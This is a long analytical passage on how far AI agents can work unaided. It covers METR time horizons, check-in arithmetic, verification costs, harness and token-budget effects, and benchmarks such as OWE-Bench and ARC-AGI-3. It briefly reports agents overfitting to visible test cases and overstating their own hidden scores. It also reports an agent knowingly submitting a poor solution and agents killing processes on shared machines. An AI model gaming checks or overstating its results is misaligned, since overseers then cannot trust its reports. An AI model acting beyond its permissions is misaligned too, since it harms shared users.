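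Repeated attempts at a task can show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, the chance of succeeding at a one-hour task twice in a row should equal the chance of succeeding at a two-hour task once. If the rate rises as the work goes on, two short runs are safer than one long run. Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the five strongest models in the original suite, the results pointed to a rising failure rate, the opposite of Ord's later view. In the larger suite, nine of the ten strongest models gave the same result, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks with timed human attempts.

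The test also assumes that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task starts out like a short one. Neither assumption can be confirmed from METR's data. An apparent rise in the failure rate could also mean that tasks become harder for an agent faster than they become longer for a person. To find out, researchers would have to run agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths.

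The repeated runs clearly show that failures cluster on particular tasks. Fithian found that when an agent attempted a METR task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent and the fitted success rates correct, the share would be about 60%. Zhao summarises an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. With a constant failure rate, it would be four times shorter.

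An agent with a 50% success rate is therefore closer to one that can do half of the tasks than to one that can do every task half the time. Users can get a success rate much higher than 50% if they learn which tasks the agent can do and delegate only those. Running the agent again helps little if they can't tell which tasks those are.

### Failure over many steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) tested more directly whether errors accumulate over a long run. Mittal gave nine models four kinds of artificial task with 2 to 32 steps, and a program checked each answer exactly. In three of them, the model had to keep account balances, track a variable or edit a string through a series of operations. In the fourth, it used a tool to follow a hidden chain in which each link revealed only the next. Across 10,664 attempts, a constant success rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36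 combinations of model and task.

The hidden-chain task, the closest to real agent work, had the steepest decline:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

These results don't fit a constant success rate per step. At a constant rate, Qwen2.5-72B's 87% at eight steps would imply 76% at 16, but it managed 13%. Qwen2.5-7B fell to 7% at four steps and then did better on longer chains. That is probably noise, because every rate in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so each may rest on only 15 attempts.

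Mittal's projections to real workloads don't follow from the study's own figures either. The study reports an average success rate of 61% per step and projects 42% success on an eight-step task, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The projected 24% success at a hundred steps would need a per-step rate of nearly 99%.

Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long attempts to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising failure rate. But agents in the study rarely recovered from an error, so many of the later steps came from attempts that had already gone wrong. Accuracy would decline in the same way if the chance of making a first mistake stayed constant.

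The models are also old or small, with none from the generation measured for the 2026 horizons, and the tasks gave agents no tests for finding and repairing mistakes. The study is reasonable evidence that uncorrected errors ruin long chains of dependent steps, but its per-step rates are not a basis for predicting how a current coding agent will do over several hours.

### Why METR's data stop short of high success rates

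METR fits a curve with two parameters, so results on much longer tasks affect its estimate of the 80% horizon. METR calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check" and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one. Its own suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted on LessWrong, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none of the six lasting two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. Those six failures pulled the fitted curve down, so the model's 50% horizon came out at 59 minutes even though it succeeded on more than half of the one-to-two-hour tasks. A METR employee replied that other curves give the same exponential growth over time. However, the ratio between one model's two horizons depends much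 more on the choice of curve than the growth trend does.

The 80% horizon also depends on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty for its length or a task picked at random. Zhao describes an analysis by Jonas Moss in which this choice changes the horizon about tenfold.

Researchers can't yet reliably measure time horizons at higher success rates. Kwa and colleagues said in 2025 that they couldn't confidently measure them at 95%. To measure them at 99%, METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no agent could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

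### When a low success rate is enough

The rate a deployer needs depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a person could do a task in *t* hours, and checking the agent's version takes *v* hours. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the check always catches a failure, the person spends *v* hours checking and, with probability 1 − *p*, another *t* hours doing the task after all. Delegation saves time when

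$$v + (1-p)\,t < t, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{v}{t}$$

Delegating a five-hour task that takes one hour to check breaks even at a 20% success rate. At 50%, the person spends 3.5 hours on average instead of five. The time spent writing the instructions should also count toward *v*. The rule leaves out the cost of running the agent and any value in a failed attempt.

By this rule, delegating can make sense even when the success rate is low. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. At that rate, a six-hour task is worth delegating if instructing the agent and checking its work take less than about two hours. Naam calculated 80% horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, but these matter mainly to people who need an 80% success rate.

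The same rule applies to someone who keeps rerunning the agent until it succeeds, provided the runs are independent. The average number of attempts is then 1/*p*, and *v*/*p* is less than *t* under the same condition. But failures cluster on particular tasks, so a second attempt is less likely to succeed than the first. Among tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third and always failed another third. If it has an even chance on each of the rest, its overall success rate is 50%, but after one failure the chance that a second run succeeds is only one in six. That is below the 20% needed for the five-hour task, so on average the person saves time by trying the agent once, but not by rerunning it after a failure.

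The rule also explains why someone might give an agent a project it will probably fail. If Sumner had worked on the Bun translation eight hours a day for all 11 days, he would have spent only 1.5% of the 6,000 or so hours he thought engineers would need. Because he had a test suite that could expose a failure, the attempt was a good use of his time even if the agent was very unlikely to succeed.

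If someone can check a scientific analysis only by repeating it, checking takes about as long as doing the work (*v* is close to *t*), so even an agent that is right 90% of the time saves almost no time.

### Failures that the check misses

Real checks miss things. Let *c* be the share of failures that the check catches, and *L* the hours that an uncaught failure eventually costs, including the repair and any damage. A failure then costs *ct* + (1 − *c*)*L* hours on average, and delegation saves time when

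$$p > 1 - \frac{t - v}{c\,t + (1-c)\,L}$$

If *c* is 1, this reduces to *v*/*t*. The table shows the required success rate for the five-hour task with a one-hour check.

| Cost of an uncaught failure | Check catches 95% | Check catches 80% | Check catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 h | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 h | 30% | 50% | 68% |
| 50 h | 45% | 71% | 85% |
| 200 h | 73% | 91% | 96% |

If an uncaught failure loses no more time than redoing the task would take, the required success rate stays at 20%. If it loses a working week or more, the required rate depends heavily on the share of failures that checking catches. With no checking, delegation is worthwhile only if *p* > 1 − *t*/*L*, where *p* is the success rate, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *L* is the time lost to a failure. METR says that some tasks that are hard to verify and where reliability is critical need success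 rates of 98% or more before they are worth automating. The formula gives 98% for an unchecked five-hour task if a failure loses 250 hours.

Catch rates in practice may be well below 95%, even for code. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software fixes, because the code was poor or broke conventions. If an agent's work is acceptable 30% of the time, that would mean the tests caught only about 57% of the failures. Many of those faults would be easy to fix later, so *L* may be small. People can miss failures too, since Anthropic's paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as they worked through the prompts.

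The horizon that matters to a deployer is the task length at which the agent's success rate falls to the required rate. If a check always takes a fifth of the time the task would take and catches every failure, the required rate is 20%. For the agent with a 40-hour horizon and a typical slope, METR's curve falls to that rate at about 200 hours, or five working weeks. If the failure rate per hour were constant, the limit would be 93 hours. If the check misses one failure in five, and each miss costs ten times as much as the task, the required rate is 71% and the limit on METR's curve falls to about 14 hours.

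## How far human check-ins extend the work an agent can do

A limit of 14 hours applies when the agent works through the whole job and a person checks it once, at the end. People who use agents often check the result partway through, correct it and have the agent continue. METR's tests don't allow this, because the agent has nobody to ask. With help between short turns, an agent can finish a job that it would probably fail alone.

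The assisted horizon is the longest task, measured in human task time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate when a person may check in a stated number of times. With no check-ins, it is the ordinary time horizon, so the difference between the two is how much the check-ins add.

### An eight-hour job in eight parts

Take an agent with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. METR's formula gives it a 35% chance on an eight-hour job and a 77% chance on a one-hour job. Now suppose a person splits the eight-hour job into eight one-hour parts, all of which must be right. The person checks each part and, if it is wrong, tells the agent to do it again. With up to *r* retries per part and a success rate of *p* on each attempt, the whole job succeeds with probability

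$$P = \big(1 - (1-p)^{\,r+1}\big)^8$$

| How the agent does the job | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| One unaided attempt at all eight hours | 35% |
| Eight parts, no correction | 12% |
| Eight parts, one corrected retry for each | 64% |
| Eight parts, two corrected retries for each | 90% |

All of the gain comes from someone noticing that a part of the job is wrong and having the agent redo it. Splitting the job does not help by itself, and here it does harm.

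The fall from 35% to 12% shows that a real eight-hour job differs from eight typical one-hour tasks done in a row. Its parts may be easier than separate tasks of the same length, or the agent may repair some of its own mistakes. If each part succeeded 88% of the time, the whole job would succeed 35% of the time without corrections, matching the unaided agent, and 89% of the time with one retry per part. Under Ord's constant failure rate, the job succeeds 25% of the time whether or not it is split.

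A person can also use corrections where they are needed instead of allowing the same number for each part. If the person has 12 check-ins for the whole job and uses one after every attempt, the job succeeds when at least eight of the 12 attempts do, which happens 88% of the time.

By the same calculation, with 12 check-ins and one-hour parts, this agent's horizon is nine hours at 50% success and eight hours at 80%. Without help, it is four hours at 50% and 48 minutes at 80%. The check-ins roughly double the 50% horizon and make the 80% horizon ten times as long. Help therefore matters far more to a deployer who needs reliable results than one would expect from METR's headline figure.

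The length of job an agent can complete with human check-ins grows roughly in proportion to the number of check-ins. Each check-in moves the job forward by about 46 minutes on average, because 77% of the one-hour attempts succeed. An agent would need about 24 check-ins to have a 50% chance of completing an 18-hour job.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

A retry after a failure seems less likely to succeed than the first attempt, though the example treats them as equally likely. In METR's repeated runs, agents tended to either pass a given task every time or fail it every time. If half of the failures came from parts the agent could never do, no number of retries would raise the eight-hour job's chance above 37%. If all of the failures did, the chance would stay at 12%. A person can get past such parts only by telling the agent something it didn't know, changing the method or doing the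 part themselves.

The example also assumes that the person catches every failure. If they catch 80% of failures, one retry per part gives a 47% chance of success instead of 64%, and even unlimited retries give only 63%. If they catch half, one retry gives 29%, which is worse than leaving the agent alone with the whole job. These figures are for a chain of typical one-hour tasks, and a chain of easier parts would succeed more often.

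Azevedo (2026) shows in *Minimal Oversight* that partial checking can make an agent look more competent than it is, which Azevedo calls masking. In one example, the agent's measured success rate is 67% and a reviewer catches and fixes 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. Anyone who judges the agent by the finished work will overestimate its competence by about 35%, and may then cut back the reviewing that raised the figure to 90%.

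His formula also gives the share of work a reviewer must check. If the agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of errors and the finished work must be 80% right, the reviewer must check at least 85% of the output. These results come from a mathematical model and simulations, without data on real reviewers. But masking is a real problem for any log that records only how a job ended.

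Dividing a long task is harder than the example suggests. METR reserves the term "long task" for work whose parts depend on one another, and a person has to do some of that work to divide it cleanly into eight parts. An error in the second part may not show up until the sixth, after the agent has built on it, so correcting it means redoing several hours of work instead of one.

An agent also can't always go back and start a part again. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied how many times an agent could fail in the video game Minecraft before it had to call a human expert. On a fairly easy task, making a wooden sword, the agent succeeded every time with limits of up to five failures. On a harder task with more stages, making a stone pickaxe, success fell sharply once the limit went above three, because an agent that kept trying could get into a state it couldn't recover from.

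Most of the saving in the expert's effort came from letting the agent fail two or three times before it got help, which did little harm to performance. Waiting longer led to very poor results on the harder task. The experiment covers two tasks in a game and one fairly small model, so the thresholds won't carry over to office work, though the timing of help probably matters there too.

### Success by task length in real conversations

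The largest data set that bears on the assisted horizon comes from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026). It contains a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and a million records from its API, sampled from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the task had succeeded. The report plots success against task length for different types of work.

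| | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| What one record contains | One request and one response | A whole conversation, often of many turns |
| Average human task time | 1.7 h | 3.1 h |
| Average success rate | 49% | 67% |
| Task length at which success falls to 50% | 3.5 h | about 19 h |

According to Anthropic (2026), most of the conversations involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's 50% horizon for that model was about two hours. The API figure is nearly twice that, and the Claude.ai figure is more than nine times that. Appel and colleagues suggest that conversation breaks a complex job into smaller steps and lets the user correct course after each one, as in the worked example.

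The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation. Success on Claude.ai declines so slowly with task length that Appel and colleagues had to extend a straight line to find where it would reach 50%. If that line runs close to the platform's averages, it drops by only about one percentage point per extra hour, so a five-point error in Claude's grading of its own work would move the 50% point by about five hours.

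Correction also probably doesn't explain the whole difference. By the arithmetic in the worked example, an agent with a two-hour horizon would need about 29 check-ins on one-hour parts to reach 19 hours at 50% success. Claude estimated that the average Claude.ai task took the person and the AI about 15 minutes together. Nineteen-hour jobs surely take longer than that, but 29 careful reviews would be a lot for a chat.

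The API figure has a different weakness, because single API calls look better or worse than METR's two hours depending on how the records are weighted. A straight line fitted with equal weight on every API record would pass through their averages, so it would cross 50% somewhere below 1.7 hours. The published line crosses at 3.5 hours, presumably because it gives common types of work with low success rates less weight than the overall average does.

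API records don't reliably show unaided work either. Some come from the middle of a longer session, and Anthropic can't link them to what came before or after. A response that completes one step of a job could look like a failure to complete the whole job, or like a success at a much smaller one.

Users presumably brought Claude few tasks that they expected it to fail or that would take too long to explain, so the measured success rates overstate how well it would do on a representative sample of work. API customers also tend to pick tasks that they can automate, while Claude.ai users pick tasks that benefit from going back and forth. Some of the gap between 3.5 and 19 hours therefore comes from differences in the work, such as the larger share of coursework on Claude.ai and of programming on the API.

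Task selection can also hide progress. Appel and colleagues point out that a better model might not improve these curves, because users may respond by giving it harder versions of similar tasks.

In the March edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) found that more experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were also more likely to get successful responses. An assisted horizon therefore depends on the person as well as the agent, and a novice and an expert using the same model will have different ones. The API and Claude.ai figures are consistent with the claim that help extends what an agent can finish, but we can't use them to measure by how much.

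### How often successful work needed help

OpenAI's records come closer because they separate tasks with human intervention from those without it. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in its September data involved an intervention, and OpenAI says the need for steering rises with task complexity.

If at least half of the successes involved human help, the overall success rate was at least double the unaided rate. In March, agents finished 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, which would put the overall rate at 26% or more. By October, the unaided rate was 35%. If at least half of the successes still involved help, the overall rate would have been at least 70%, but the share needing help may well have fallen as the agents improved. These estimates are rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

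It also attributes every success in which people took part to their help. Some of those tasks would have succeeded anyway, since users interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Researchers may also step in mainly when a task looks worth saving and abandon the others. Measuring the effect of the help would require withholding it from some tasks at random.

In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each task they had done with an agent. Of the 588 tasks with both a difficulty and a response on record, people got the work moving again in 76%, and the agent recovered alone in 23%.

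| Kind of human help | Share of the 588 tasks |
|---|---|
| Adding context or clarifying what was wanted | 35.2% |
| Diagnosing the problem or changing the method | 34.7% |
| Editing part of the work directly | 3.2% |
| Taking the task over | 0.7% |

People mostly gave the agent information and let it do the work, including during later revisions. When the main output needed substantial revision, the AI made the changes after human feedback in 75% of cases, and a person edited it directly in 19%. Such feedback could help an agent complete a part it would otherwise fail every time, because the agent starts its next attempt with information it didn't have before.

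Participants may have forgotten difficulties that the agent solved on its own, which would make people look more necessary than they were. The sample also seems to be mostly successful work. Participants left only 1% of the difficulties unresolved and rejected only 1% of the main outputs, a much better record than OpenAI's. So the shares are better evidence of what helpful check-ins contain than of how often check-ins rescue a task.

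### Tests that add a user

Researchers have begun to add the missing exchange between user and agent to benchmarks. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) uses a language model to play the user in existing software-engineering tasks. The simulated user starts from the original task, then clarifies and refines the requirements as the agent works, following patterns that Baumann and colleagues found in real coding sessions. One separate component checks that the conversation is realistic, and another checks whether the agent has completed the task. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) likewise turns software benchmarks into long coding sessions led by a user.

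*SWE-DIVE* also limits the number of turns, to stop an agent from continuing indefinitely on a task it can't solve. Varying that limit on tasks with known human times could measure assisted horizons directly, but only for a particular simulated user. A language model that holds the full task description never gets tired or forgets what it asked for. It could also reveal more of the solution than a real user would know. A fair test would have to limit what the simulated user knows as well as how often it can speak.

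### What the help costs in attention

Adding check-ins can make an assisted horizon very long, so the figure is of little use without the human time those check-ins take. Some of that time also benefits later runs. *MatHarness* (2026), a study of agents in materials science, separates human interventions that build a capability once from those that every run needs.

In its case study on alloys, people told the system which hardware to use for simulations of different sizes and stopped it from killing processes on shared machines. They then wrote these corrections into reusable instructions, so nobody had to repeat them. If a first run needed 12 such corrections and four decisions that recur in every run, it would take 16 interventions. Each later run would take four, so the average over ten runs would be 5.2.

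*MatHarness* proposes measuring autonomy by counting only the recurring interventions. This is reasonable for a laboratory that repeatedly runs similar studies, but it overstates the autonomy of a system that faces something new each month, because each new kind of job will need its own one-time corrections.

For interventions that recur, the length of each piece of work matters. Some of the checking time, *v* in the checking-cost rule, is spent reading and testing the work, and grows in proportion to it. Some is the same however small the piece is, because the person has to stop what they were doing and remember where the job stood.

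The table is for the agent with the 4-hour horizon, assuming that the person checking catches every failure and that retries succeed as often as first attempts. Each check takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do that part, plus a fixed number of minutes. The entries are minutes of the checker's attention per hour of human task time completed.

| Human task time of each part | Fixed cost of 1 min | Fixed cost of 5 min | Fixed cost of 15 min |
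|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 11 | 28 | 72 |
| 30 min | 9 | 19 | 42 |
| 1 h | 9 | 14 | 27 |
| 2 h | 10 | 13 | 21 |
| 4 h | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| 8 h | 17 | 19 | 22 |

Someone who is already watching the agent has almost no fixed overhead per check and does best with parts of an hour or less. Someone who has to return from other work for each check does best with parts of about four hours. If each check covers 15 minutes' worth of work and has a fixed overhead of 15 minutes, supervision takes longer than doing the job by hand.

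People probably need more time to catch up at a check-in the longer they have been away. *Atlas* (2026) presents a tool for researchers who return to a long unattended run and have to work out which of the agent's decisions mattered, how those decisions shaped the output, and whether the run advanced their research at all. Other tools that it discusses keep the person present, for instance by letting them plan and carry out steps with the agent. This makes each check-in quick, but the person can't do much else in the meantime.

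People's attention for checking AI work already seems scarce. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), scientists reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI output as other stages of research became easier. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT. Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more expertise. A follow-up in chat takes seconds, so the study provides little evidence about the effort needed to review hours of agent work.

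OpenAI's researchers are probably checking much of their agents' work lightly, even allowing for agent hours that need little review. In the table's model, checking a part that would take a person two hours takes 17 minutes, including a fixed five minutes. An agent that works three times as fast as a person finishes such a part in 40 minutes, so it needs about 25 minutes of attention for each hour it runs. A researcher at OpenAI who did nothing but watch agents would have seven and a half minutes per agent hour.

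### What short turns mean

When check-ins take little effort, good use of a capable agent would probably involve short turns. If the agent works three to ten times as fast as a person, a part of the job that would take a person an hour takes the agent 6 to 20 minutes. A user can finish an eight-hour job this way, twice the agent's unaided horizon, without any turn coming near the 42 minutes that Anthropic found at the 99.9th percentile.

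This weakens the argument that deployers hold agents back, to the extent that the argument relies on turn length. Without the corrections, though, the agent in the example would fail almost two times in three, so this doesn't support the claim that agents could do the same job alone.

Short turns are a sign that an agent is needlessly restricted when its check-ins change nothing. Claude Code users approve well over 90% of permission prompts, so most of those pauses can't have improved the work, although the few rejections may have prevented some serious mistakes. By contrast, the answer to a question about which password format to keep may decide whether the job succeeds.

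Two developers can have identical logs of ten-minute turns while one just clicks through approvals and the other catches a wrong result in one of every four parts of the job. Longer turns would save the first developer time but leave the second with a broken program. To tell the two apart, a company would have to record whether each human input changed what the agent did next, or let a random sample of jobs run without the input and compare the results.

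## How the test set-up and the product set-up change the result

METR's tests don't include a user who corrects the agent partway through. The harness also differs between the tests and products. The same model can finish much longer work in one harness than in another, so a test may understate or overstate what people get from a product built on that model.

### What a harness does

Suppose an agent gets a request to fix a program that crashes on certain files. The harness sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies by choosing a tool, and the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back. This loop may repeat hundreds of times.

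The conversation eventually outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account in one call. Some harnesses then drop the oldest messages. Others use compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary so the work can continue. A harness can also retry when a tool fails, or start subagents that search the code in a separate conversation and report only what they found. It also needs a stopping rule. Usually the run ends when the model declares the job finished or runs out of time or tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

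Test harnesses can be very simple. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes one for cybersecurity tasks in which the agent has to find a hidden string, called a flag. The agent had an isolated Linux machine and five tools, including one for submitting the flag. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens.

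Some of these rules raise the score and others lower it. The agent found out when a flag was wrong and could try again. Few real jobs give such reliable feedback. But the attempt ended when the context window filled up, whereas a product with compaction would have carried on.

| | Typical test | Coding product |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Fixed number of tokens or hours | Whatever the user's plan and patience allow |
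| End of the run | The agent submits its work or the budget runs out | The agent reports back and the user may reply |
| Risky actions | The agent acts freely in an isolated machine | The agent may need permission, depending on settings |
| Unclear request | The agent has to guess | The agent can ask |
| Standing instructions | Much the same for every model | Written for one family of models |

### METR's harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

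METR runs most of its tests in two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop that takes one action after another. In Triframe, before each action, one subagent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. The harness carries out only the top-rated action.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argued that much of the recent improvement in real-world coding had come from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. It said METR's chart would not show this improvement because METR's own harness was "almost certainly worse". In the comments, a METR staff member replied that METR had tested both products.

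METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two products with METR's own harnesses. In February, a METR researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the larger task suite, then compared the results with METR's existing runs of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Preliminary measurements suggested that each model did better in that harness than in METR's other one, so each product was compared with the METR harness that seemed to work better for its model.

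The researcher added messages that told the agent how many tokens it had left, then read the transcripts of tasks where the products did much worse. The researcher also regraded some correct answers that had failed only because they contained a stray space or line break.

METR compared the horizons by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the draws, almost a tie, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR considers neither difference statistically significant, though the GPT-5 result somewhat favors Triframe over Codex, the product. Earlier trials with other Claude and OpenAI models hadn't shown major improvements either.

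With few long tasks in the suite, a moderate advantage could still have gone unnoticed. If a harness raised success on tasks near the horizon from 50% to 59%, the gain would be hard to detect, but it would lengthen the horizon by half under METR's formula with a typical slope of 0.6. Raising success to 65% would double the horizon.

The tie is probably not due to too small a token budget. The researcher worried that Claude Code might need more than the 8 million tokens METR allowed Opus 4.5, but when they reran it with 32 million, the horizon barely changed.

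The transcripts suggest that the lack of a user also affected the results. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report offering to save the changes if the user wanted. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A developer watching the run would have told it to try something else. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and check in often. The comparison may therefore underrate the products in ordinary use but still be accurate for unattended work.

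### When the harness throws away what the model has learned

The harness mattered far more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

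The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

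| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra needed little extra reasoning when its memory was kept intact. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the cases Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs were also about 3.7 times as fast and used half as many tokens.

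OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see only its past moves and brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

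OpenAI benefits from the higher number, but ARC Prize itself ran the adapter test of Astra. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* says that Claude Opus 5, a model from an OpenAI rival, achieved that score in the team's own harness, against an official score of 30.16%. The 99.95% is a vendor's figure, and the two scores may not cover the same games.

One reason the harness matters so much here and so little in METR's comparison is where an agent keeps what it learns. In an unfamiliar game, the rules the model has worked out exist only in its reasoning and notes, so a harness that deletes the reasoning deletes most of its progress. In a software task, the edited code and test results stay on disk, and the model knew the programming language before it started. Another reason is that METR's four harnesses differed mainly in their subagents and prompts, whereas ARC Prize's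 differed in whether the model kept its earlier reasoning.

Memory probably matters more as software jobs get longer. An agent that spends days on a project has to remember why it rejected an approach, and the code doesn't record that. Cursor needed fresh agents for its weeks-long projects because the old ones drifted. METR's tie came from models and tasks with horizons of a few hours, so it is weak evidence about the week-long tasks METR has since added.

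A change of harness can also be mistaken for progress in the models. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still a very large improvement for one generation.

### How much time and text the agent may use

Researchers also have to decide how much computation an agent can use on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the amount a task needs rises with the time it takes a skilled person. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks that determine a high time horizon. Newer models gain the most from a higher limit, so one that was ample for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

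The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates improved by up to 25% across seven benchmarks. If that is a relative gain, a 50% success rate would become 62.5%, and METR's formula would give a horizon 1.8 times as long. If it means percentage points, the horizon would be about 3.6 times as long.

AISI deliberately keeps a low limit of 2.5 million tokens when it measures cybersecurity horizons. Without this cap, AISI says, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. The cap and a simple harness make models comparable with one another but understate what each can do. Elsewhere AISI allows up to 100 million tokens. It finds that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate. If a doubling added four percentage points, going from 2.5 million to 100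 million tokens would add about 21 points, and the next four points would need another 100 million tokens.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) tested the effect of time on 26 engineering tasks. Agents had 4 to 18 hours per task to speed up database software, design an electric aircraft, train small language models or locate the faults behind an earthquake sequence. There was no pass mark. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% meant the best result that the task's writers thought attainable. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 44.2%.

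Six models also worked under shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full time. All did better with more time, but their ranking changed. Astra led Fable by five to seven points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable was ten points ahead at the full limit, so short runs alone would not have shown which model was better at long ones.

The time limit changed the result even when agents didn't reach it. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours for the same task. With the eight-hour limit, it scored 14 points higher on the aircraft design and seven points higher on a storm-surge forecast, although most of those runs finished within four hours. It often stopped work on the aircraft after about one hour when told it had four.

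Fable 5.2 used 82–88% of whatever time it was given in *OWE-Bench*, but Fable 5.1 largely ignored requested durations on the closed tasks in *AgentTime*. An agent may put more effort into a test with a generous deadline than into a product user's task, since users rarely mention deadlines.

A user with limited agent time also has to choose between one long run and several short ones. On five of the tasks, Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with the better of two half-length runs, chosen by their scores on the practice cases. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher. More attempts are a poor replacement for a longer run on work like this, at least for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models they tried.

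### Results on the cases an agent can see

*OWE-Bench* also tested how well agents judge their own finished work. An agent could practise on example cases, and a separate program then scored its final version on hidden ones. On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could score the work on both sets, it did 18 points better on the example cases. When they asked the models to forecast their scores on the hidden cases, the forecasts were 21 points too high on average.

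The agents estimated their own score during nearly nine out of ten runs, but they checked their work against cases like the ones they already had. Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt two example machine parts perfectly from drawings, then missed basic features of similar hidden parts. GPT-6.1 Sol was asked to speed up the software that runs any program in a small version of Python, but it sped up the practice programs instead.

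Cole and colleagues extended finished runs on two tasks by an hour and told the agents to check each change against the example cases and keep the old version unless the new one was better. The agents became more cautious and left their work unchanged in 18% of runs instead of 3%, but the hidden scores didn't improve.

The 18-point gap probably overstates the problem for ordinary work. In two tasks, the hidden cases came from different machines or regions by design, and without those tasks the gap is 12 points. The task writers also rejected tasks on which frontier agents already scored well, which may have favoured tasks with hidden cases that agents fail.

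Still, the comparison shows that a test can overstate an agent's ability without anyone cheating, because the score will be too high if the marker uses the same cases the agent practised on. Usage data have the same weakness. Anthropic treats passing tests as one sign that a coding session was a verified success, yet on the software tasks in *OWE-Bench*, one attempt in seven passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden workloads.

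### Three horizons for one model

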